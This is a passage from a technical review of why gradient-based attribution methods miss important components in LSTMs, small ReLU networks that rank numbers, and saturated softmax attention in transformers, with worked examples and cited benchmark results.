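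Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such settings. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, using weights of 127 to saturate the gates. It is correct at any length. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, and the best one failed from 73 a's onwards because its count leaked. The two networks fit the training data equally well, but with a common penalty on large weights, the loss was about 37,000 for the hand-built network and 42 for the trained one. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) also found that trained LSTMs learn to count, though slightly imprecisely. Hao's counter therefore uses a realistic mechanism, but its gates are sharper than those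 training is likely to produce.

Measurements of gates in networks trained on real text are mixed. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found most input and forget gates of a translation model near 0.5, where a sigmoid is steepest. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported nearly binary gates in the upper layers of models that predict text letter by letter, and much more diffuse ones in the first layer. But they counted a gate as saturated below 0.1 or above 0.9, and at 0.9 a sigmoid still has a slope of 0.09, over a third of its maximum, compared with 0.0003 at an input of 8. For a recurrent language model with 1.4 billion weights, *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) reports an average of about 0.95 for the forget gate and 0.50 for the input gate, with individual values close to 0 and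 1.

So the objection is right about degree, and completely blank maps should be rare in trained LSTMs. But trained gates don't always stay soft. Li and colleagues changed the training procedure to push input and forget gates towards 0 or 1, and their language model predicted text slightly better. A developer could adopt such a procedure for compression, one of its advertised benefits, and make gradient attributions worse without noticing.

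Gradient attributions did better in tests on trained LSTMs where the correct scores were known. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Subtraction requires the network to use its gates to remember which number came first. On both tasks, gradient × input and a variant of LRP gave scores that had the correct signs and correlated almost perfectly with the numbers. Occlusion did so only on addition. The test is easy, though, and the longer *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the LRP variant got worse with more memory cells.

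Bastings and colleagues' own experiment is closer to Hao's subsequences. They inserted two special tokens into real reviews and comments and made the label depend on their order. The LSTMs learned the rule almost perfectly. Depending on the dataset, 81% to 92% of the tokens that gradient × input ranked in the top two were the inserted ones. In another version, one token set the label only if a second token was also present, and the figure fell to between 35% and 76%. The second token acts as a selector in this version, which may explain the drop.

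Increasing IG's steps from 100 to 1,000 changed its results by no more than 3% on these LSTMs, so very narrow jumps were probably not the problem. Even when precision is high, a developer can learn from high scores on both tokens that the pair matters, but not whether the rule depends on their order or only on their presence.

### Saliency that fades over time

Soft gates have a problem of their own. Follow the gradient back along a memory cell from the last step $T$ to an earlier step $t$:

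$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T\,(1 - \tanh^2 c_T)\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

Each step multiplies the gradient by another forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.95, 8% of the gradient is left after 50 steps and 0.6% after 100. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) call this vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their approximation also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, but along the memory cell those two factors apply only once, at the end.

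To test for it, they generated noise with 100 features over 100 time steps and shifted a block of it up or down depending on the class. They measured how much the saliency maps overlapped with the input. This measure also counts the noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1.

| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap, LSTM | Overlap, with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
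| Early | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The early block is weak evidence against saliency. The LSTM had hardly learned to use it, with 53.4% accuracy on two classes, so a blank map there is roughly correct. The middle block is a real false negative, because the network depended on it and the map did not highlight it. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) also reports that little gradient reached the early steps of an LSTM that stayed near chance, and that more did once the LSTM had learned the task from a different mix of training examples. Fading can therefore mean that the model did not retain the early input, and an analyst should check this before concluding that the attribution is wrong.

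Ismail and colleagues' fix, input-cell attention, feeds each step a weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route to early inputs. All the modified networks in the table reached 100% accuracy. But the fix changes the model, so it can't be used to explain an LSTM that is already trained and deployed.

### Later networks with known mechanisms

Zhang and colleagues extended the hand-built approach to images, with a network that counts pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. IG passed their test when its baseline was the actual background colour, a dark grey with the value 20 in each channel, but failed with the usual black baseline. They also showed that a designed dataset can't replace a designed network, because a trained model may not use the features the designers intended. One model classified its training images perfectly using only the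 objects at the edges, although the designers had meant the objects in the centre to matter too.

In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier from explicit ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Two gradient-based methods, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, had a precision of 0.7 on pixels that counted for the answer, but 0.44 and 0.47 on pixels that counted against it. Brandt and colleagues concede that trained models are closer to the ones people use, but consider the supposed ground truth for trained models less reliable.

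Exhaustive testing avoids that trade-off if the network is small enough. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a vision model constrained by a connectome, a map of the connections in a real brain. It replaced each of 604 connections in turn and measured the effect, across 20 combinations of model and behaviour. In one version of the test, IG left 127 of the 400 most important connections out of its top 40, while the first-order estimate left out 72.

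## Networks trained to report a position or order a list

A position in a list is about the simplest discrete answer a network can give. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained to give such answers. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters (trained weights), intended as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC believes it more or less completely understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432.

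ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. Nobody seems to have published a test of gradient attribution on these networks, but much of the result can be worked out from their weights.

### Two numbers

These networks have one layer of ReLUs and no bias terms. They start from a hidden state $h_0 = 0$, update it with each number $x_t$, and use the final state to compute one score, or logit, for each position:

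$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The position with the highest logit is the answer, counting from 0.

For two numbers, the trained network has 10 parameters and gets about 1 in 13,000 inputs wrong. ARC's analysis of it led to a handcrafted version that is always right and whose weights are all 1 or −1. After the first number, its two neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. The difference between them is $x_0$, whatever its sign, so the second step can compare it with $x_1$:

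$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)\big)$$

The output weights then subtract one neuron from the other, which undoes the clipping:

$$\text{logits} = (x_1 - x_0,\ x_0 - x_1)$$

For the inputs 3 and 1, the logits are −2 and 2. The network answers "position 1", which is where the smaller number stands.

The logit margin, second minus first, is $2(x_0 - x_1)$. Its gradient is $(2, -2)$ whichever number is larger. The gradient of the earlier comparison $a - b$ was also constant. The gradient of the answer is zero except at a tie.

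| Inputs | Answer | Margin | Gradient of margin | Gradient × input | IG from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | position 1 | 4 | (2, −2) | (6, −2) | (2, 2) |
| 13, 11 | position 1 | 4 | (2, −2) | (26, −22) | (2, 2) |
| 1, 3 | position 0 | −4 | (2, −2) | (2, −6) | (−2, −2) |

Adding 10 to both numbers changes neither the answer nor the margin, but it makes the second number's score eleven times as large. The scores mostly reflect how far the numbers are from zero, which is irrelevant to their order.

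The last column uses a better baseline, in which both numbers equal their average. Each number then gets half the margin, and the sign shows which position won. This baseline works because it represents a tie, and the margin measures the distance from a tie. It works less well in a longer trained network, where the logits may differ even when all the inputs are equal.

The trained two-number network behaves much like the handcrafted one. ARC showed that its margin is piecewise linear and has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ on every piece, with both coefficients positive. The coefficients vary in size between pieces, but the gradient is always positive for the first number and negative for the second.

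### Why integrated gradients add nothing

With no biases and a starting state of zero, doubling every input doubles every neuron and every logit. In general $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

so the slope is the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to the input. IG averages that slope, and the average of a constant is the constant. From a zero baseline, IG therefore equals gradient × input for every network in this family, however long the list.

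Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for all bias-free ReLU networks. They present it as an advantage because a single backward pass replaces IG's many gradient calculations, and they find that removing the biases from ordinary networks reduces accuracy surprisingly little. But the equivalence also means that IG can't correct anything that gradient × input gets wrong in these networks.

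The completeness check doesn't help either. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the output of a bias-free ReLU network equals the sum of its gradient × input scores. The scores in the table, 26 and −22, therefore add up to the margin of 4, even though individually they give little information about the comparison.

IG does worse when applied to the reported position instead of the logits. Multiplying a list by a positive number doesn't change its order, so the position is constant everywhere on the path after the baseline. It can jump only at the baseline, where all the numbers tie, and IG gives every number a score of zero. If the software breaks ties by choosing position 0 and the right answer is also position 0, these zero scores still pass the completeness check.

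### Values have slopes, ranks do not

Computing the second-largest *value* differs from computing its position. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, explain that sorting is piecewise linear. Each sorted value is one of the inputs, so it has a slope of 1 with respect to that input. Ranking is piecewise constant, so its derivatives are zero or undefined.

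*LapSum* (2025) writes the rank of a number $r_i$, counted from the bottom, as a sum of comparisons:

$$\mathrm{rank}(r_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} H(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $H$ is a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The rank depends on every other number in the list, but through terms that all have a slope of zero.

Both papers replace hard ranks with smooth ones so that networks containing them can learn. *LapSum* turns each step into a ramp whose width the user sets. In the list 5, 3, 1, the derivative of the soft rank of 3 with respect to the 5 is about −0.07 with a width of 1, and about −0.00000001 with a width of 0.1. The gradient is useful only where the ramp is wide enough to blur the order. Like input-cell attention, soft ranking changes the model, so it can't explain a network that is already trained.

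### The numbers that lost

ARC's 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons. It finds the right position for 95.3% of random inputs. ARC could not explain all of it, but did find that two of the neurons keep a running maximum. One holds the highest number before the latest one, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the sequence 2, 7, 4, 9 they hold approximately these values:

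| Latest number | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest before it (at least 0) | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Excess over that | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

When the network reads the 4, the second neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 7) = 0$, which indicates that 4 is not a new maximum. The ReLU clips the negative difference, so the neuron's slope with respect to both numbers is zero. IG from a zero baseline also gives zero, because its path scales both numbers by the same factor and their difference never becomes positive.

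Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, made this comparison visible by adding a rule called RevealCancel to their DeepLIFT method. The rule separates the positive and negative parts of a unit's input and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they can be added. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 7)$, adding the 4 first raises the output from 0 to 4, while adding it after the −7 changes nothing, so the 4 gets a score of 2. By the same calculation, the −7 gets −2.

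In one simulation, a DNA sequence belonged to a class only if it contained two particular patterns. Gradient × input and IG sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. RevealCancel's scores still depend on the distance from zero. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(14 - 17)$ they are 7 and −7, although the comparison is just as close. Shrikumar and colleagues also left open how to assign credit through a dedicated max operation rather than one built from ReLUs.

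As in max-pooling, the gradient of a maximum goes entirely to the largest number, even though every other number has to be lower for that number to be the maximum. This matters for ARC's network because other neurons compute *leave-one-out maxima*, the highest number in the list when one particular position is ignored. Comparing a leave-one-out maximum with the full maximum shows whether the ignored number was the largest. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

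If the inputs are distinct and at least two are positive, nine of the ten leave-one-out maxima equal the largest input, and the tenth, which leaves out the largest, equals the second-largest. The ten maxima therefore have nonzero gradients only with respect to those two inputs. The trained network's gradients are less tidy, because some of its neurons also subtract the latest input and most of the others have dense connections that ARC could not decipher.

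The eight losing numbers affect the correct answer even though the maxima pass them no gradient. Suppose we replace one of the ten inputs with a new random draw from the same distribution. If the replaced number was one of the eight, the correct answer changes whenever the new draw exceeds the original second-largest. This happens when the new draw is among the top two of eleven random numbers, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. Replacing the largest or second-largest changes the correct answer with a probability of 9/11, or 82%. When we add these probabilities over all ten positions, the eight losing numbers account for 47% of the total.

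Setting a losing number to zero instead leaves the correct answer unchanged if the top two numbers are positive, so the number should then get a score of zero. Martin Keane, who commented on ARC's post, tried something similar on the trained network. Setting every input except the largest two to zero raised its accuracy to 100%, so the other eight inputs had only been causing errors. However, Keane first had to identify the two largest numbers, which is most of the network's task.

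Keane also found that part of the answer depends on which neurons are clipped. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, a group of neurons clips in a different pattern for each distance between the two numbers. A very small change to the inputs usually doesn't change this pattern, so the gradient measures how the logits respond while the pattern is fixed, but not how the inputs determine the pattern.

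### Transformers that reverse and sort

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained larger networks on two related tasks: reversing a list of whole numbers and sorting it. Each model was a four-layer transformer with four attention heads and one MLP in each layer. An MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11.

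Ye ranked the 20 components by the size of the gradient of the model's error with respect to each component's weights. A second ranking used ablation, which replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much accuracy the model lost. Ye calls components that rank much lower by gradient than by ablation "hidden heroes", and those that rank much higher "gradient bloats".

| | Reversal | Sorting |
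|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, mean over training runs | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Lowest and highest run | 0.59, 0.82 | −0.18, 0.64 |
| Accuracy lost without the top two hidden heroes | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost without the top two gradient bloats | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |

Gradient size was a good guide on the reversal task but a poor one on the sorting task. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave nearly the same correlations, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the difference.

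Ye proposes that redundancy explains this, rather than a failure of gradients to detect discrete comparisons. If either of two heads can perform the same computation, removing one does little harm, but removing both does a lot. On sorting, removing a single gradient bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

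That figure overstates the effect because it divides the joint loss by the average loss from a single component. A fairer comparison is with the sum of the individual losses. The ten sorting models had 35 such heads, an average of 3.5 per model, which gives an expected loss of around 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

Redundancy also casts doubt on the single-component ablations used here as ground truth. Hao's occlusion test had the same weakness on "abab", where no single letter mattered. On the sorting task, removing the top two gradient bloats did more damage than removing the top two hidden heroes, so the gradient ranking was a better guide to the effect of removing pairs than the single ablations that had seemed to refute it.

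The hidden heroes are the more worrying category because they are false negatives. On the sorting task, more than half of these heads were in the last layer, where gradients were on average 3.3 times smaller than in the second layer. Ranking all 20 components together therefore puts late heads at a disadvantage, whatever they do. Ranking heads within each layer would remove this effect.

Ye measured weight gradients, which also differ from the attributions discussed so far. A weight gradient shows how the error would respond to a small change in the weight during training, not how much a component contributed to a particular answer. Engineers use it to decide which parts of a network to prune. Ye compared the gradient with activation patching on one model and found a correlation of −0.445, but called the check preliminary.

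The measure also leaves out the query-key path. Ye used only the gradients of a head's value and output weights, to keep routing from confounding the comparison. A head that matters because of where it attends could therefore score low because the measure excludes the weights that determine where it attends. In the sorting model whose attention Ye plotted, the hidden heroes attended in structured, position-sensitive patterns and the gradient bloats attended diffusely. This is consistent with the heroes doing routing, but Ye did not test whether they do.

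Gradients did better on reversal, which is purely positional, than on sorting, so position alone can't be the problem. In reversal, the position to copy from depends only on the list's length and the current position, so the same lookup works for any numbers, and the value weights carry whatever the head copies. To sort a list, the model must compare the numbers before it can select a position to copy from. Ye attributes the larger gap on sorting to these comparisons, which the late layers carry out. This explanation is compatible with redundancy.

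### Transformers with a known circuit

A model whose *circuit* (the components and connections that perform the task) is known in advance provides better ground truth than single ablations. The software tool Tracr produces such models by compiling short programs into transformer weights. Several groups have used these models to test methods for finding circuits.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which tests connections by patching them and removes those with little effect. The paper compared ACDC with two gradient-based methods, one that learns which components to keep by gradient descent and one that scores components by their gradients. One of the two Tracr models in the comparison reverses a list. ACDC recovered that model's circuit better than the gradient-based methods, but it performed poorly on both models when the replacement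 activations came from another input. It recovered both circuits perfectly when the replacement activations were zeros.

Gradients can't explain ACDC's failure, because ACDC runs the model instead of estimating effects from gradients. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, attribute the failure to patching from another input, which removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. In one of the Tracr circuits, a connection carries only position, which is the same in both lists, so patching it replaces a vector with an identical one.

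In the attribution patching formula, the patched value minus the clean value is then zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient is. The finite effect is also zero. Only a different replacement, such as zeros or an input in which the positions differ, can reveal this excluded path.

Miller and colleagues point out that zeros can push a model far outside its normal range of activations. This hardly matters in a Tracr model, because most activations are zero anyway.

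That sparseness also makes the circuits in Tracr models easy to find. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, recovered the Tracr circuits for reversing and sorting lists without using the model's gradients. They trained a small network to compress each attention head's output into a code, then looked for codes that occurred only on examples that need the circuit. This method ranked every true component above every other component. The result doesn't show that the method would do as well on a trained model.

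In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic test by training ordinary transformers to follow the circuits of Tracr models. During training they swapped activations between inputs, rewarded the transformer for responding as the circuit would, and penalised any effect from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights look much like those of a normally trained model.

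They then compared five methods on 16 of these models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, was clearly the worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time. EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients along a path, did much better with only ten samples. ACDC scores higher than EAP-IG in 55.5% of such random comparisons.

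Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.099), but with only 16 models, that is weak evidence that they are equal. The evidence that EAP-IG improves on plain EAP is much stronger (p = 0.0006).

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, perhaps because they had trained each model until it matched its circuit perfectly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) likewise attributes EAP's underestimates to saturation, which EAP-IG reduces by averaging gradients along the path from the altered input to the clean one.

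However, small gradients alone can't explain EAP's poor results. The comparison depends only on how each method ranks connections, and dividing every gradient by a thousand leaves the ranking unchanged. Small gradients distort the ranking only if some shrink much more than others, or if rounding errors are large relative to them. Saturated units inside the network are a more likely cause of a bad ranking than a confident final output, because they would shrink the scores along only some paths, while a confident output would shrink all the scores by a similar factor.

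The evaluation can't show whether routing was the difficulty. Gupta and colleagues counted a whole attention head as part of the circuit if its query, key or value was, so a method could get full credit for finding a head while missing the query-key path. Most of the 16 tasks also involve little ordering. Several only require classifying or altering each token separately, such as checking whether a word has an odd number of letters.

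Gupta and colleagues have since added 69 models to the collection, including two that are more suitable. One reverses its input, and the other replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. That count is the number's rank, so running EAP and EAP-IG on the second model, with separate scores for queries, keys and values, would directly test whether path averaging recovers a comparison that the plain gradient misses.

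## Softmax attention in language models

A transformer uses the softmax in an attention head to select a position to copy from. The derivative of the softmax shows when a gradient can detect that choice.

### The derivative of one score

For one attention head at one position in the text, let $s_j$ be the head's score for position $j$ and $A_j$ the resulting attention weight, as before. Let $z$ be the output to explain, such as the model's logit for the predicted word, and let $g_k = \partial z/\partial A_k$ be the sensitivity of $z$ to the weight on position $k$. The head outputs a weighted sum of the values, so $g_k$ depends on position $k$ only through its value, and two positions with the same value have the same $g$.

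Raising $s_j$ increases the weight on $j$ and takes weight from every other position:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1 - A_j), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = -A_j A_k \quad (k \ne j)$$

The chain rule adds up the consequences for the output:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = g_j A_j (1 - A_j) - \sum_{k \ne j} g_k A_j A_k$$

Since $1 - A_j$ is the sum of all the other weights, this simplifies to

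$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_k A_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula to explain why attributions miss influential attention scores. Values enter the formula only as differences between positions. If every position had the same value, the scores would not matter, because the head would copy that value regardless of where it attended.

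We can also write the derivative as a product. Let $\bar g_{-j}$ be the average of $g$ over all positions except $j$, weighted by attention. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1 - A_j)\,\big(g_j - \bar g_{-j}\big).$$

The factor $A_j(1 - A_j)$ measures how easily the weight on $j$ changes. The factor in brackets measures how much the output changes when that weight does. If either factor is close to zero, so is the derivative.

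The rest of the query-key path has the same problem. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that the derivative for a query is a sum of score derivatives, each multiplied by a key, and that the derivative for a key is a similar sum over queries. If the score derivatives vanish, the queries and keys get no credit, and nor does anything earlier in the model that affects the output only through them.

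### One position with nearly all the weight

Saturation makes $A_j(1 - A_j)$ small. This factor is 0.25 when a position has half the weight, but only 0.0099 when it has 99%.

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 5 and 0. The first has a weight of 0.993. A patch that lowers its score to −5 reduces the weight to 0.007, a change of −0.99. The slope at the starting point is 0.0066, so the gradient predicts a change of $-10 \times 0.0066$, or about −0.07. The error depends heavily on how far ahead the first token was:

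| Lead before the patch | Weight | True change when the lead reverses | Gradient estimate | True change ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.39 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.91 | −0.27 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.99 | −0.07 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −1.00 | −0.005 | 186 |

A head with 73% of its attention on one token therefore doesn't cause a large error in the gradient estimate. Even at 95%, the estimate is probably accurate enough to rank the component near the top. The serious errors come from heads that effectively look up a single position.

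A saturated head doesn't always produce a false negative. If the patch reduces the lead from 8 to 6, the weight falls by only 0.002, so a low attribution is correct. False negatives occur when the patch moves the head off the plateau, as when two prompts make it attend to different tokens.

Training can push heads towards this state. Agarwal and colleagues write the derivative of the training loss with respect to a position's score as the attention weight on that position times the difference between its $g$ and the average. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of any position whose value reduces the loss more than average. Greater attention to that position makes its value more specialised, which raises its score further. They note that attention patterns often settle early in training, while the values continue to change. A head with very small score derivatives may therefore have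 learned its lookup well.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adjust Softmax*, treat the same flatness as an obstacle to training and report that extreme weights are frequent. They multiply each weight by its own score, which adds $A_j$ to the derivative of the weight on $j$ and keeps that derivative from vanishing when $A_j$ is near 1. In their experiments this improved text prediction, but usually only slightly. On a collection of books, for example, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 30.53 to 30.29 with one common position encoding. These small gains suggest that saturation doesn't prevent models from learning to route. Like input-cell attention, this fix can't be used to explain an existing model.

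### Several positions with the same content

The derivative can also vanish when no single position dominates. Edin and colleagues give an example with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values of (1, 1, 0). The head's output is 1. For the first position, the formula gives

$$0.5 \times \big[0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)\big] = 0,$$

and the second position gets the same result. Suppressing either score moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*.

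A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but with scores of 10, 10 and 0, the third weight is only about 0.00002. If the output is the sum of the first two weights, its derivative with respect to each of the first two scores is about 0.00001. Lowering one of those scores to −10 reduces the output only from 0.99998 to 0.99995, but lowering both reduces it to 0.0001.

Activation patching also misses these positions if it changes one score at a time. The zero gradient correctly estimates the effect of changing one score, so it is a false negative only for the joint effect of the two positions. Edin and colleagues compare this to computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers both shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier would not save the prisoner, but the two are jointly responsible for the death.

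Their proof covers any number of positions. Choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and call a position significant if its weight exceeds $\varepsilon$. Assume that all significant positions have the same $g$. In the sum over $k$, each significant position then contributes zero because $g_j - g_k = 0$, while each remaining position has a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. So for every significant position $j$,

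$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, A_j \sum_{k\ \text{not significant}} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The assumption holds automatically if only one position is significant, so ordinary saturation is a special case. In self-repair, a group of interchangeable positions is saturated together. Small changes can't reveal the group's effect, even if they shift all of its scores at once, but a large joint change can. In the example with scores of 10, 10 and 0, the derivative with respect to a joint shift in the first two is only 0.00002.

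The gradient is larger when the weights are less extreme. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the values are still 1, 1 and 0, the derivative of the output with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.08. These two positions still partly compensate for each other, so removing one lowers the output by 0.13, while removing both lowers it by 0.8.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They kept only the sets of attention weights that contained at least one of the 1% most important weights, ranked by $g_j A_j$. They counted a set as a case of self-repair if at least two positions in it had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $g$ (a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean). Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

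That count is only a rough guide to how often gradients vanish. In a long text, a hundred positions with weights of 0.009 each fall below the threshold but together receive 90% of the attention, so the derivative need not be small. The count also depends on any component that all the values share. Because the weights sum to one, this component reaches the output unchanged whatever the attention scores are. It adds the same amount to every $g$, which makes the values of $g$ look nearly equal relative to their mean without changing any derivative.

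The ablations are better evidence. Edin and colleagues took the cases they had identified and suppressed the two largest scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, so self-repair does occur in trained models, even if its frequency is uncertain.

### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to systematically compare attribution patching with exact patching and with other fast approximations. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights. They scored the query, key, value and output of every attention head separately at every token position, and scored MLP neurons in separate experiments.

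In one test, Kramár and colleagues used two short prompts that each name a city and ask for its country. The clean prompt names Barcelona, and the other names Beijing. They patched the attention components of the 12-billion-weight model one at a time, ranked them by true effect, and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys.

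Saturation would explain this pattern, since queries and keys act through the softmax while values and head outputs do not. The attention weights support this explanation, because for many of the misranked queries and keys, the patch changed at least one weight by a large amount. Saturation could not have caused this kind of error in a component whose patch barely changed the attention weights.

Even so, attribution patching beat every other fast method they tested. None of the alternatives used gradients:

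- *Subsampling* patches random sets of components many times, then compares the average effect of the sets that include a component with the average of those that don't.
- *Blocks* patches fixed groups, then searches inside the groups with the largest effects.
- *Hierarchical* search does the same with groups inside larger groups.

All three assume that the effects of components roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs of the model each method needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the runs needed to check candidates individually. Attribution patching needed the fewest, and their improved version, AtP\*, needed even fewer.

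This result is compatible with severe false negatives because attribution patching takes so little compute that an analyst can check many wrongly ranked candidates before an alternative has produced its ranking. AtP\* still ranked a small minority of components too low, so finding 90% of the important ones took much less work than finding all of them.

The advantage also held on two unrelated passages of text, where a patch disrupts much more than one fact, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective there. But the study used few prompts and one model family, and it evaluated the methods by the rankings they produced. It doesn't show that the estimated effect sizes are accurate, so an analyst who needs those sizes still has to measure them by patching.

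### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\* corrects the estimates for queries and keys by calculating the softmax exactly and using a gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the method combines the query from the second prompt with the keys from the clean prompt to get the patched attention weights. The estimate is then

$$\hat I = \sum_k \big(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\, g_k.$$

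In the two-token example, this replaces the estimated change of −0.07 with the true change of −0.99. The head's output is linear in the values, so the only remaining error comes from later parts of the model.

Patching a key changes only one score for each query that can attend to it. The other weights grow or shrink but keep their proportions to one another. The log-odds of the new weight equal the old log-odds plus the change in score:

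$$\ln\frac{A'_j}{1 - A'_j} = \ln\frac{A_j}{1 - A_j} + \Delta s_j$$

The estimated effect through one query is $(A'_j - A_j)(g_j - \bar g_{-j})$, where $A'_j$ is the new weight, and the method sums this over all queries. Kramár and colleagues use the shortcut to avoid recomputing a whole row of attention weights for every pair of key and query, so the number of operations in a head grows with the square of the prompt's length instead of the cube. Across all queries and keys, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

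On the Barcelona prompts, the correction removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from AtP\*. This is the strongest evidence that saturation caused the false negatives, because the correction changes only how the softmax is handled.

The correction treats self-repair differently for queries and keys. Patching a query can change every score at once. If it moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0, 1), the estimate is $-0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = -1$, which equals the true change. Patching a key changes only the score at its own position, so $g_j - \bar g_{-j}$ is still zero, and so is the estimate. This is correct for one key, but the method can't show that two keys matter together.

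A larger gap remains earlier in the model, because the correction applies to queries and keys but not to the neurons and heads that supply their information. An early neuron that determines where a later head attends still gets its score from the ordinary gradient through the saturated softmax. Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that scores connections between components and applies the correction where a connection enters a query or key. This would help with direct connections, but not with multi-step chains whose attribution still depends on gradients.

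The results also depend on the direction of patching. On a set of John-and-Mary-style prompts, AtP\* looked notably worse when Kramár and colleagues put clean activations into the other prompt than when they did the reverse. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Effects that cancel

AtP\* also addresses false negatives unrelated to attention patterns, which can occur when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

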